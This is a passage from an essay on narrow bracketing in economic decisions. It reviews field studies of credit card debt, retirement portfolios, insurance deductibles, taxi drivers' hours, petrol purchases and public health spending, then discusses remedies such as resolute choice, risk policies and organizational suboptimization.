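Economists who doubt that narrow bracketing matters expect its losses to be either small or short-lived. Someone who loses ten pence in an experiment has little reason to change how she makes decisions, but if the same habit cost her a tenth of her income, she would probably notice and learn. To test this in the field, a researcher has to know what else the person could have chosen and rule out other explanations for the choice.

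### Savings beside card debt

Many Americans keep savings in the bank while they owe money on credit cards. In late 2021 savings accounts paid an average of 0.06% a year and cards charged 16.13%, so someone who kept $1,000 in savings instead of paying down her card lost about $161 a year. A person who thinks about her savings and her debt separately might never compare the two rates.

In *Credit Card Debt Puzzle*, Greene and Stavins (2022) studied 2,391 cardholders who answered a survey in 2019 and recorded all their payments for three days. Of these cardholders, 42% owed at least $100 on their cards and also held at least $100 in cash, prepaid cards and bank accounts. On average, this group owed almost $6,400 and held $5,400. At 2021 interest rates, putting all $5,400 towards the debt would have saved them about $870 a year, or 1.1% of their average household income before tax.

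Households that used all the money in their bank accounts to repay card debt would have had nothing left for the rent. They spent $4,171 a month on average, and paid more than 80% of their bills by value from bank accounts. If they had kept one month's spending in the bank, they could have repaid about $1,230 and saved roughly $200 a year, or 0.3% of household income. Even that may be too much to repay, because people also need money for emergencies, and a bank can cut a card's limit just when its customer wants to borrow again.

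The average person in this group therefore doesn't have a dominated combination of savings and debt. In a month when her card limit falls and the rent is due, she is better off with the cash. Someone whose savings far exceed any bill she could expect doesn't have this reason to keep them, but Greene and Stavins found that only 40% of the group had more savings than card debt. Only 34% could meet a $2,000 emergency from their liquid assets, compared with 65% of cardholders who had savings but little or no card debt. Most of the group seem to be short of cash, which explains their behaviour better than narrow bracketing does.

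Americans now owe about $1.27 trillion on their credit cards, according to The Century Foundation's *Interest Nation*, so even one percentage point of avoidable interest would cost them $12.7 billion a year.

### Repayments on several cards

The need for cash can't explain how people divide a repayment between two credit cards, since the same amount leaves their account either way. The cheapest method is to pay the minimum on every card and put the rest towards the one with the highest interest rate. In *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2019) used linked records of British people's cards to see whether cardholders did this.

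People tended to match each card's share of repayments to its share of the total balance, and this rule accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in repayments.

Suppose a woman owes £3,000 on a card that charges 25% interest and £3,000 on one that charges 15%. After making the minimum payments, she has £200 a month left to put towards the debt. If she splits it equally between the cards instead of using it all to pay down the more expensive one, she pays about £55 more interest in the first year, or about 0.2% of a £30,000 income.

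Her repayments are strictly dominated, because another division of the same money, paid on the same dates, would leave her owing less whatever happened. People don't seem to correct this mistake. Gathergood and colleagues found that people misallocated just as much when more money was at stake, and that individuals kept to the same rule over time. If they were avoiding the effort of working out the best division, they should have taken more care when it would save them more.

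It is less clear that narrow bracketing is the cause. Someone who looks at each card separately and repays a tenth of its balance will split repayments in proportion to the balances, but so will someone who considers both cards together and goes by the balances instead of the interest rates. A follow-up with American credit records, *How Do Americans Repay Their Debt?*, can't show how much Americans overpay, because the records don't include interest rates.

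### Retirement contributions

The evidence for narrow bracketing is clearer in a study of an American employer that matched its employees' retirement contributions. At first the employees chose how to invest their own contributions and the firm chose how to invest the match. Later the firm let employees choose how to invest both at once.

Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2009), in *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice*, found that employees had ignored their employer's matching contributions when they invested their own money. Once employees could also choose how to invest the match, they used the same mix for both contributions that they had previously chosen for their own. Their combined investments therefore changed sharply, although their preferences apparently had not.

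Suppose an employee wants 60% of her savings in shares. She contributes $200 a month, and her employer adds $100 and invests it all in shares. If she ignores the match and puts 60% of her own money into shares, she has $220 of the $300 in shares, or 73%. She could have had the mix she wanted by putting 40% of her own money into shares.

The rule change works like joint presentation in the laboratory, and it eliminates most other explanations. In *The Flypaper Effect in Individual Investor Asset Allocation*, Choi and colleagues also studied a firm that twice changed how it initially invested its matching contributions. Employees could have moved the matching money at once to get a better combination, yet most neither moved it nor adjusted their own contributions to compensate.

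The loss is probably small, however. A standard formula values a portfolio at its average return minus a penalty that rises with its variance. At the historical returns given earlier, if 60% in shares suits the employee best, holding 73% costs her the equivalent of about 0.1% of her portfolio a year. The loss would be larger if the employer invested the match in its own shares, because one company's shares are much riskier than a broad fund.

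Her portfolio is merely suboptimal. It has a higher average return than the one she wanted, so a bolder investor with the same choices would be pleased with it.

### The price of a low deductible

A deductible is the part of a loss that a household pays before its insurer pays anything. Liberty Street Economics (2026) explains that insurers use deductibles partly because they can't see how well people look after their homes. If insurers could see this, theory predicts that households would do best with no deductible. It is therefore reasonable for a household to want a low deductible, although the price of getting one may be unreasonable.

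*(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (Sydnor, 2010) used data on home insurance customers to compare the extra premium for a low deductible with the expected value of the extra cover. Most customers chose a low deductible, although they paid well above the expected value for it. A standard model could explain these choices only by assuming implausibly high risk aversion.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a homeowner pays an extra $100 a year to lower her deductible from $1,000 to $500, and has a 4% chance of making a claim. The extra cover is worth $20 a year on average, so she gives up $80, or 0.1% of an income of $80,000. In 96 years out of 100 she spends $100 for nothing, and in the other four she is $400 better off. For this to be worthwhile,

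0.96 × 100 × (value of a dollar without a claim) ≤ 0.04 × 400 × (value of a dollar after a claim).

A dollar must therefore be worth at least six times as much to her after a loss of $600 to $1,000 as in an ordinary year. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept the offer only if she owned little more than $1,000 in total, and homeowners usually own far more.

She might defend the purchase by saying she couldn't find $1,000 quickly, and many of the people with card debt couldn't. But if she saved the $100 each year instead, she would have the extra $500 after five years without a claim.

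Narrow bracketing explains part of her choice, since the risk looks important only when she considers it apart from everything else she owns. Loss aversion doesn't explain the rest, because the cover is worth only $50 to her even if she treats the premium as an ordinary expense and weights the loss 2.5 times as heavily. She must also overestimate her chance of a claim, give too much weight to a small chance, or follow an insurance agent's suggestion without thinking about the price.

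Like Samuelson's colleague, she would probably choose differently if she considered the decision over many years. Over twenty years she would pay $2,000 extra, and would come out ahead only if she made five or more claims. The probability of that is about one in a thousand. Because she could still come out ahead, her choice is suboptimal but not dominated.

Her choice to insure the house risk would become part of a dominated combination if she also turned down cheaper insurance on a similar risk. Suppose she declines to pay $50 a year to remove an independent 4% risk of losing $500 on her car. She could have had the same odds and $50 more by insuring the car risk and keeping the house risk.

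### Taxi drivers' daily targets

New York taxi drivers who rent their cabs can decide when to stop work each day. Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock and colleagues proposed in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997) that many drivers stop once they reach a daily income target. These drivers would work short shifts on busy days, when they earn more per hour, and long shifts on slow days.

Suppose a driver has a daily earnings target of $240. On a busy day he earns $30 an hour and stops after eight hours, and on a slow day he earns $20 an hour and works for twelve. He makes $480 in twenty hours. If he had worked ten hours each day, he would have made $500, without needing to predict which day would be busy. As long as he cares only about his total hours and earnings, his combination is dominated.

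Camerer and colleagues studied three samples of drivers' trip sheets. In two of them, drivers clearly worked fewer hours when hourly earnings were higher. The researchers estimated that drivers could have earned about 5% more by dividing the same total hours equally between days. This would be a large loss, and the obvious explanation is that drivers bracketed one day at a time.

However, the result is sensitive to errors in the records. Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by the hours worked, so a trip sheet that overstates the hours makes hourly earnings look too low. Long shifts then appear to fall on bad days even if they don't. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using what other drivers earned on the same day.

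In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Henry Farber (2015) repeated the analysis with far more data, using electronic records of all New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. He found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, even when the increase was unexpected. Few drivers cut their hours sharply when earnings rose, as they would if they were working toward a daily target. New drivers who responded least to better earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed learned to respond more.

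Farber's records deserve more weight because they cover far more shifts, but they don't rule out that some drivers had targets. Camerer and colleagues found the strongest signs of targets among inexperienced drivers, which fits Farber's evidence that drivers learn. Here people do seem to correct the mistake themselves, perhaps because a driver feels the effects of a long, slow day every time he works one.

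### Petrol budgets

The switch to cheaper petrol that Kőszegi and Matějka tried to explain is one of the mistakes that cost too little for anyone to learn from them. Hastings and Shapiro (2013), in *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, measured it using 10.5 million purchases by 61,494 American households between 2006 and 2009.

Their test compares a rise in petrol prices with an equivalent fall in income. If every grade rises by $1 a gallon, a typical household that keeps buying the same amount has about $1,200 a year less for everything else. This should affect its choice of grade in the same way as a $1,200 fall in income. But the price rise increased regular petrol's share of purchases by 1.4 percentage points, while a $1,000 fall in income would increase it by less than 0.1. For lost income alone to explain the change, the price rise would have had to cost each household more than $17,000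 a year.

At the end of 2008, for example, households were cutting back because of the financial crisis, but they switched to more expensive grades of petrol when petrol prices fell.

Hastings and Shapiro could not explain the pattern by people driving different cars, driving more slowly or learning that regular petrol was good enough. People also did not choose cheaper milk or orange juice when petrol prices rose, as they might have done if they had felt poorer in general. They seem to have judged petrol spending separately from their other spending. A model in which households try to keep petrol spending near its usual level fitted the data best, though models of loss aversion and of attention to prices fitted almost as well after some changes.

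Many households made this mistake, but they lost very little by it. About 61% made at least one choice that they would have made differently if they had treated all their money alike, but these choices were only 0.6% of purchases. Households made 55 purchases a year of about 12 gallons each, and premium cost roughly 20 cents a gallon more than regular, so the mistake redirected less than $1 a year per household, or under 0.001% of the average income in the sample.

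Many drivers may even have gained from it, because most modern cars run well on regular petrol. For drivers who value premium equally at all times, the choices are dominated, but the loss is small. The price gap between grades tends to narrow slightly when petrol is expensive, so they could have bought the same amount of premium for less by buying it when prices were high.

### Lives saved per dollar

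The largest estimates concern public spending. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995) collected figures for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. The median cost was $42,000 per year of life saved, but some interventions saved more money than they cost and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

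Tammy Tengs and John Graham then used national figures for 185 programmes to estimate what would happen if the country moved money from the expensive programmes to the cheap ones. In a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), Tengs estimated that the programmes cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The same money could have saved 1,230,000 years if it had gone to the most cost-effective programmes first. Tengs and Graham estimated that this would have prevented another 60,200 deaths a year.

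Tengs gives the example of moving $45,000 a year from controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants to screening black newborns for sickle cell disease. The screening would save 192 years of life. The emission control costs $5.4 million per year of life saved, so cutting $45,000 from it would lose about three days of life.

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objects that much of this money was never spent, so it could not have been reallocated. The 185 programmes included 90 environmental measures, and the government had not implemented 79 of them. Tengs told a Senate committee that the study had counted only 20 of the 185 programmes as entirely unimplemented. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 of those 79 measures as partly in force. Tengs replied that companies might have adopted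 some of them voluntarily, but a company would have little reason to pay so much for benefits that go mainly to other people.

This objection seriously weakens the total. It also counts against narrow bracketing as the explanation, since officials had often rejected the most expensive measures because of their cost. Heinzerling adds that the estimate ignores benefits other than lives saved, such as environmental ones. The sickle cell screening example still holds, because experts estimated that 20% of black newborns went without the test while the emission controls were fully in force.

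But no single person chose both programmes. Hospitals, companies, Congress and agencies pay for them from different budgets, and each answers to different people. A company that faces strict emission rules can't spend the savings from weaker ones on newborns. Politicians may also gain more support by responding to an alarming hazard than by paying for a cheap test, even if they know which would save more lives. Their choices can be bad for the public even when they serve the politicians' own goals.

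### New drugs in England

A more recent estimate comes from England, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new drugs to recommend to the National Health Service (NHS). *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared the health gained from drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 with the health that the same money could have produced elsewhere. It measured health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

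The drugs cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion and, as Euronews (2024) reports, gave 19.8 million patients nearly 3.75 million QALYs. Other NHS services could have produced 5 million QALYs with the same money, 1.25 million more.

Naci and colleagues did not identify which services lost funding, so they estimated the health lost from an average cost of about £15,000 per QALY. LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS new medicine spending* adds that NICE had redacted some of the figures the researchers needed. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, points out in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* that companies pay back spending on branded medicines above an agreed rate of growth. The industry has an interest in the answer, but these payments do affect the drugs' net cost.

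NICE considers drugs one at a time, which looks like narrow bracketing but, as in Robert's hospital, does no harm if every decision uses a single price per QALY that reflects what the money could do elsewhere. NICE's usual limit is £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, while *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* puts the actual cost of a QALY in the NHS at £5,000 to £15,000. The loss therefore comes mainly from setting the price too high, and considering several drugs together at that price wouldn't prevent it.

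NICE also deliberately accepts much higher prices, of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, for treating some very rare diseases. Other patients may lose 6 to 60 QALYs for each one gained this way. One possible reason is the rule of rescue, the urge to save identifiable people in danger whatever the expense, and another is politics. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2024) says lobbying almost always pushes NICE's limit in the direction that would do more harm to public health.

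### How the losses compare

The household figures below are rough. The ones for repayments, retirement savings and deductibles come from the worked examples above rather than from averages in the studies.

| Case | Approximate loss | Could the same chooser have had a strictly better combination? |
|---|---|---|
| Savings beside card debt | 0.3% of household income | Only with more cash than she could need |
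| Repayments on several cards | 0.2% of income | Yes |
| Retirement contributions | 0.1% of the portfolio a year | No, only one that suited her better |
| Low deductible | 0.1% of income | Not from this choice alone |
| Taxi drivers with a daily target | 5% of earnings | Yes, but few drivers seem to have one |
| Petrol grades | Under 0.001% of income | Yes, by a tiny amount |
| American life-saving programmes | 52% of the achievable years of life | Yes in years of life, but there was no single chooser |
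| New drugs in England | 25% of the achievable QALYs | Possibly for the NHS as a whole, but mainly because of the price limit |

Card repayments are the best example of a persistent dominated result. Each household loses little, but the same person could have chosen a better combination of repayments at no extra cost or risk. The retirement study is the best evidence that bracketing itself changes what people choose, although its result is suboptimal, not dominated.

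The public programmes have by far the largest losses, but they are the weakest evidence about individual bracketing. Households' measured losses are mostly well under 1% of income. A person could make several such mistakes a year and struggle to see the effect in her bank balance, which may be why the mistakes persist.

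## Whether plans and policies prevent the loss

People are unlikely to learn to avoid a loss too small to notice in a bank balance, so a person who wants to stop making dominated choices needs a method. She could compare every combination of choices each time she decides, choose the best plan and keep to it, predict what she will do later and plan around that, or adopt one rule for all risks below a certain size. These methods differ in how much she has to know, work out and remember.

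### A decision in three steps

Suppose the smallholder with the old boiler has learned to plan by totals. She has £20,000 and logarithmic utility, and she knows on Sunday that she will face these decisions:

- Sunday: book a boiler replacement for £752, with no right to cancel, or don't book
- Monday: harvest early for a sure £240, or wait for a 25% chance of a £1,000 crop
- Tuesday, if she hasn't booked: replace the boiler for £750, or leave it and run a 75% risk of a £1,000 breakdown

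She won't find out what happens to the crop or the boiler until later. Her one remaining old habit is that on Tuesday, with a £750 bill in front of her, she will forget about the crop and prefer to gamble on the boiler.

| Plan | Possible totals | Value to her on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Don't book, wait, replace | 25%: +£250; 75%: −£750 | −£505 |
| Book, wait | 25%: +£248; 75%: −£752 | −£507 |
| Don't book, wait, leave | 6.25%: +£1,000; 37.5%: £0; 56.25%: −£1,000 | −£509 |
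| Don't book, harvest early, replace | −£510 for certain | −£510 |
| Book, harvest early | −£512 for certain | −£512 |
| Don't book, harvest early, leave | 25%: +£240; 75%: −£760 | −£515 |

With full broad bracketing, she would compare totals again on Tuesday. She would remember that the crop is still in the field, see that replacing the boiler is worth about £5 more to her than leaving it, and replace it willingly.

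Resolute choice means that she adopts the best plan and carries it out, even when she would not choose a later step if she were deciding afresh. She declines the booking, waits for the crop and replaces the boiler on Tuesday, even though she would rather gamble.

A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and plans around them. The economist Lotito traces the problem behind this approach to Robert Strotz, who in 1956 described a consumer choosing a plan of future consumption. The smallholder predicts that she will leave the boiler on Tuesday if she can, so she rules out the first plan in the table. Booking and waiting is the best remaining plan. She pays £2 to make herself do something she could have done for nothing, which leaves her £2 worse off whatever happens to the crop.

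A standing risk policy is a rule that she applies to each decision separately. Hers might be to choose the option with the better average outcome for any sum up to £1,000, and the certain option when the averages are equal. Under this policy, she declines to pay the extra £2, waits for the crop because £250 is more than £240, and replaces the boiler because the averages are equal and replacing it is the certain option. Without the rule for ties, she might leave the boiler, which would be merely suboptimal.

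| Remedy | What she must know in advance | What she must work out | What she must remember | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full broad bracketing | Every decision and its options | The value of every combination still open | What she has already chosen | −£505 |
| Resolute choice | Every decision and its options | The best plan, once | The plan | −£505 |
| Sophisticated choice | The same, and her own later preferences | Her choice at every point she could reach | Only where she now stands | −£507 |
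| Standing policy | The kinds of risk she will face | One average for each option | The rule | −£505 |

Predicting her later choices saves no computation, because she has to work backwards through nearly as many possible choice points as there are combinations. With forty yes-or-no decisions, the policy needs only eighty averages, one for each option. But she needs some resolve to follow the rule on Tuesday, when she would rather gamble.

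### When prediction gives no answer

Sophisticated choice defeats the ordinary money pump. Suppose a trader offers someone with cyclic preferences a swap from X to Z, then from Z to Y, and then, for a fee, from Y back to X. She foresees that she will pay the fee if she holds Y, so she accepts Z and declines the swap to Y.

That works because the smallholder has a strict preference at every step. If she had a preferential gap between replacing the boiler and leaving it, either choice would be permissible on Tuesday. She could not predict on Sunday which she would make, so she could not tell whether the booking was worth £2.

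Gustafsson would apply his principle of caution from *Money-Pump Arguments* and have her avoid any later decision that can only hurt her, but caution has its own price. Suppose the owner of the Fabergé egg also has $100, and has a preferential gap between the two together and the wedding album, which a few dollars either way don't close. The dealer will make up to four offers and stop as soon as she accepts one:

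1. She pays him $1 to go away.
2. She pays him $2 to go away.
3. She swaps the egg and the $100 for the album.
4. She makes the same swap and pays another $1.

She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which she might accept or refuse because she prefers neither result to the other. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album and a dollar less, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so caution requires her to accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between losing $2 and getting the album, and she might do either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her $2 and could not lead to anything she prefers to losing $1. So she pays the $1, although she could have kept everything by refusing all four offers.

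A plan to refuse all four offers would save the dollar, and so would Thornley's rule about rejected options.

What she predicts she will do also depends on how far she trusts herself. Gustafsson points out that someone who could only have reached her current position by making a mistake has less reason to expect that she will choose sensibly later. He therefore prefers examples, like this one, in which the argument doesn't depend on that expectation.

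### Whether it is rational to keep to a plan

The main objection to resolute choice is that it is irrational to follow a plan you no longer have a reason to follow. Gustafsson considers six accounts of what might keep a person to the plan and rejects each as a defence against money pumps.

| What keeps her to the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| She acts against her present preference | Her preference already reflects everything she cares about, so acting against it is irrational |
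| Adopting the plan changes her preference | If she needs new preferences to escape the loss, something was wrong with the old ones |
| Adopting the plan makes her unable to deviate | People can still abandon their plans, and a real way of tying her hands would be a further option, perhaps with a price |
| She has a second-order preference for being steadfast | This is one of the things she cares about, so her ordinary preferences should already include it |
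| She values keeping to the plan for its own sake | A past decision is no reason to act once the reasons for it have gone |
| The plan decides only where she has no preference | Deviating is then not irrational either |

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued for resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He judges a way of choosing by how well it serves the chooser's ends. The chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice* describes an entrepreneur who offers his services to a sophisticated chooser for a modest fee. She accepts, although she would do better, however events turn out, by acting as her own agent for free. The smallholder's £2 booking is a fee of this kind. McClennen answers the objection by arguing that a person who can coordinate with her later self doesn't need to pay it, and that a theory of rationality should allow for this ability.

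Gustafsson answers that the advantage of having a plan is a reason to adopt it on Sunday. By Tuesday she prefers leaving the boiler to following the plan, so the plan no longer serves her ends. He would blame the wasted £2 on her preferences.

His answer is strong against someone with cyclic preferences, who still prefers to deviate after considering everything. It is weaker against the smallholder, whose preference on Tuesday doesn't reflect everything she cares about because she has forgotten the crop. The plan rests on a judgment she made with both decisions in mind, and she has better reason to trust that judgment than one she makes while considering only the bill.

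Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, gives a more limited defence of stable intentions. People with little time to deliberate need to settle some questions in advance and plan other things around the answers. They would lose this benefit if they reopened questions whenever they felt like it, so it is reasonable to have a habit of reconsidering only when something relevant has changed. For cases of temptation, Bratman adds that it can be rational for someone to keep to an intention if she would later be glad she had and would regret giving in.

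The smallholder passes this test. On Wednesday, when she has paid the bill but doesn't know the outcome of either risk, she again judges by totals and is glad she replaced the boiler. Someone who stuck to a plan that no longer did her any good would fail the test, so Bratman's defence doesn't cover every plan that McClennen's does.

Both defences assume that she can remember the plan and still understand why she made it. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* argues that commitment in McClennen's theory depends on the more basic capacities of evaluation and memory.

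### Judging the pattern

Andreou (2025), in *Dynamic Choice*, starts from series of choices that serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. On her view, a person can assess whether the whole series is rational, as well as each choice in it.

In a well-known example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a "self-torturer" wears a device with a thousand settings, each so slightly more painful than the last that he can't feel the difference. Every week he may turn it up one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each step seems worth taking, but eventually he is in such pain that he would return all the money to be back at zero.

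No single turn of the dial did the damage, so it is hard to say which one he should have refused. The dominated pair A with D presents the same problem on a smaller scale. Changing either choice alone would have given the chooser an undominated pair (B with D or A with C), so the fault lies in the combination.

Gustafsson objects that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once. If each choice and the preferences behind it are permissible, he doesn't see how a requirement on the sequence could guide anyone. One answer is that it can guide people when they plan. The self-torturer can pick a stopping point he would be content with, even though the settings on either side would have done as well. He then has a reason to stop there that comes from the pattern of his choices.

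Andreou's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the argument to people who keep some large-scale concerns over time. A person too fragmented to have any may be unable to avoid inconsistent choices. Some philosophers go further and argue that the self-torturer's cyclic preferences are themselves permissible. Budolfson (2024) explains in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* that, if so, rationality can't be identified with choice theory. The criticism of A with D doesn't depend on this conclusion, since the person who chose them may have no cyclic preferences.

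### One rule for modest risks

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made the psychological case for risk policies in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that people are too cautious because they treat each problem as unique and so overlook how separate risks offset one another.

Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, advise people to do what is best on average whenever they can afford the possible loss. They estimate that insurers pay out only about 20% of what customers spend on extended warranties and about 10% of what they spend on car-rental insurance. A person who always declines such cover will sometimes pay for a repair, but she can draw first on the premiums she has saved to cover other unexpected expenses, including those no warranty covers.

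A rule also spares people a calculation they do badly. Rabin and Bazerman describe an experiment in which Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler offered students a package of 150 gambles, worth $6 on average with about a 1 in 300 chance of losing money. Only 49% accepted. On average, the students thought the chance of a loss was one in four. When the experimenters showed students a picture of the possible totals, 90% accepted. Telling people to consider the total is therefore not enough if they have to estimate it themselves, whereas joint presentation gives them the total.

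Rabin and Bazerman make exceptions for losses that would change a person's life and for risks that are likely to go wrong together, as when one hurricane damages many insured homes. They also accept that someone who would worry throughout a holiday might sensibly buy the car insurance.

A further difficulty is that people who treat a problem as unique also ignore how similar plans have turned out, and so expect too much of their own. Kahneman and Lovallo call these optimistic predictions "bold forecasts". Excessive caution may partly offset this optimism. If the smallholder's chance of a good crop is really 22%, waiting is worth £220 and her policy costs her £20 on average. A rule that removes her caution should therefore come with a check on her forecasts.

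A policy can also make matters worse. "Take sure gains and gamble on losses" is easy to remember, but anyone who follows it will choose A and D. Choosing by average payoff avoids that pair, even when the risks are correlated.

### Narrow goals as an aid to self-control

Some people choose narrow brackets on purpose. A student who struggles to start work may do better with daily goals than with a weekly goal, even though the weekly goal allows every timetable that the daily goals do.

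Suppose an hour of study takes a student 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 10 after the exam, and she gives half weight to anything that isn't happening today. The evening before, the effort counts as 3 and the benefit as 5, so she plans to study. The next day the effort counts as 6 and the benefit still as 5, so she skips it. Now suppose she has a daily goal, and missing it would bother her that same evening by 2 units. Avoiding this raises the value of studying to 7, so she studies. With a weekly goal, she can tell herself that she will study for two hours tomorrow, so she expects no disappointment and skips the hour. Tomorrow she can reason the same way.

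Koch and Nafziger (2016) developed a theory of this kind, in which people choose how widely to bracket their goals. A broad goal has an advantage too, because a good day can make up for a bad one. If the student has flu on Wednesday, she misses her daily goal but might still meet a weekly one. Narrow goals are therefore most useful when the main threat is her own reluctance rather than bad luck.

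*Motivational Goal Bracketing* (Koch and Nafziger, 2017) reports an online experiment in which people set non-binding goals for how much they would work over one week. Some participants set a goal for each day and others set one for the whole week. Those with daily goals aimed higher in total and worked more, and Koch and Nafziger attribute the extra work to the higher goals. The result supports narrow goals, though more clearly as a way to get people to aim high than as a way to stop them from postponing work.

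Further versions of the experiment also required participants to do a minimum amount of work each day. Average performance fell because many of them dropped out.

A goal can work even when a person is free to lower it. In *Self-set Goals are Effective Self-Regulation Tools Despite Goal Revision*, Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger had some people set a goal a few days before a task and others at the start of it. The earlier goals were higher, and the people who set them worked more. This suggests that people want to do more than they feel like doing on the day, but it doesn't show that working more made them better off.

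The taxi driver with a daily target worked hours that were dominated by an equal split between busy and slow days, but the equal split is better only if he would have worked it. If he would have gone home early on both days without a target, the target may not have left him worse off.

### Decisions that arrive unannounced

People seldom have a list of the decisions they will face. Full broad bracketing, resolute choice and sophisticated choice all start with such a list, and Petersen's rule for agents with preferential gaps, set out in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, also selects among whole plans.

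Rabin and Bazerman give the example of a manager with two meetings in one morning. At the first, she turns down a sure profit of $70 million for an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. At the second, she declines an investment with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. Together, her choices give her an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of $64 million or $80 million.

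If she learns of the investment only at the second meeting, adding up the choices can't recover the better combination, because she has already given up the sure $70 million. A policy of valuing every even gamble at 60% of its worse outcome plus 40% of its better one would have secured that combination. Under this policy, the first gamble is worth $69.6 million, so she takes the sure $70 million. The investment is worth $0.4 million, so she makes it. She doesn't need to know at the first meeting that there will be a second. The policy is also one of the weighted averages that Mu and colleagues proved safe for independent gambles.

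People can still plan with partial foresight. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) models people who consider a truncated decision tree and put a subjective value on what lies beyond it. The smallholder could plan Sunday to Tuesday in detail and give the rest of the year a single rough value. If she suspects she has overlooked something, she also needs some idea of how likely it is and how good or bad it would be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains.

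A resolute chooser also has to decide which surprises justify reopening the plan. If she reopens it for every new offer, she is back to deciding one choice at a time, but if she never does, she may buy a new boiler on Tuesday as planned even though a neighbour has offered her a good one free. Bratman proposes a sensible middle course, a habit of reconsidering when something relevant changes, but she still has to recognize what is relevant.

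Daily goals need little foresight, since a person can set each one in the morning, but they help with effort and don't make her attitude to risk consistent. Of the four remedies for dominated choices, only the standing policy works fully when decisions come without warning. Deciding when to make an exception to it still requires some broad bracketing, because a person looking at one decision at a time can't tell that two risks are correlated, or that several affordable losses would together ruin her.

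## Suboptimization in organizations

In an organization, different people often make decisions that should be considered together. For example, a sales department plans campaigns and a delivery department chooses vehicles, but neither knows much about what the other is doing. In the early 1950s, operations researchers, who use scientific methods to help managers and military commanders choose between plans, named this kind of separate choice suboptimization.

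Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, warned that an analyst who optimizes by the wrong criterion is answering the wrong question. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, built on Hitch's article and defined suboptimization as choosing from a relatively narrow range of options at any level below the highest. He noted that one person can do the same by setting budgets for food, clothing and housing, then "delegating to himself" the choice of each suit and cut of meat.

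### Departments with their own measures

McKean's examples of bad criteria include sales per dollar of selling expense, which a sales department might try to maximize. Suppose a firm keeps half of each sale after paying to make the goods. One campaign costs £10,000 and brings in £200,000 of sales, and another brings in £60,000 for the same cost. The department gets £20 of sales per pound spent if it runs only the better campaign, and £13 if it runs both. It therefore drops the weaker campaign, which would have added £20,000 to the firm's profit.

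Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, discusses a navy that judges its escort formations by their chance of keeping enemy submarines out. The navy could score very well by leaving every ship in harbour. If the analyst forbids that, the highest-scoring option is probably to put very dense screens around a few convoys. But the purpose of escorts was to get shipping across the Atlantic, and a few convoys may not move enough of it. Hitch advises analysts to distrust any criterion that needs repeated restrictions to avoid absurd results.

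If head office decided everything, it would have too many combinations to compare, as Hitch (1955) points out in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*. He held that separate choices can be sound if the criterion used at each level is consistent with the aims of the level above.

This applies to units that share a goal. When they don't, the loss comes from conflicting interests. *The problem of suboptimization* gives the example of wolves that would each rather let the rest of the pack hunt.

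### Twenty-three projects

In *Misbehaving* (2015), Richard Thaler describes a meeting with 23 executives who each ran one of a media company's publications. He asked them to imagine a project with an even chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million for their division. Only three would accept it. When Thaler asked the chief executive how many of the projects he would want if all 23 were independent, he said he wanted all of them.

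| | Three projects | All 23 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | $1.5 million | $11.5 million |
| Chance of an overall loss | 12.5% | 4.7% |
| Chance of losing more than $3 million | 0% | 1.7% |

The executives' caution would cost the company $10 million on average and make an overall loss more likely. It would also rule out the largest losses, so the result is suboptimal but not dominated.

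One executive explained that a success might earn him a bonus of three months' salary, while a failure could cost him his job, so he was judging his personal gamble correctly. Thaler puts much of the blame on the boss. This seems right, because an executive has reason to refuse good risks if the company will judge him by the result of one project. In that case, head office is the one bracketing narrowly when it evaluates its managers. It could instead adopt a risk policy like the one that protects a single person, and promise not to punish anyone who followed it and was unlucky.

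The company's policy, like a single person's, would need an exception for risks that go wrong together. If all 23 projects depended on the same advertising market, the company might have an even chance of losing $23 million.

Survey evidence suggests that such caution is common. *Overcoming a Bias Against Risk* (Tim Koller, Dan Lovallo and Zane Williams, 2012) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,500 executives from 90 countries. The executives considered a $100 million investment that would either return $400 million or lose everything, and gave the highest chance of loss they would accept. The investment breaks even on average at a 75% chance of loss, but most would accept no more than 20%, where the average profit is $220 million. Their answers changed little when the investment was only $10 million, although a large company has much less reason to fear losing that amount. The question was hypothetical,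 and the answers don't show whether the executives were protecting their careers or considering the project by itself.

### A price for a shared resource

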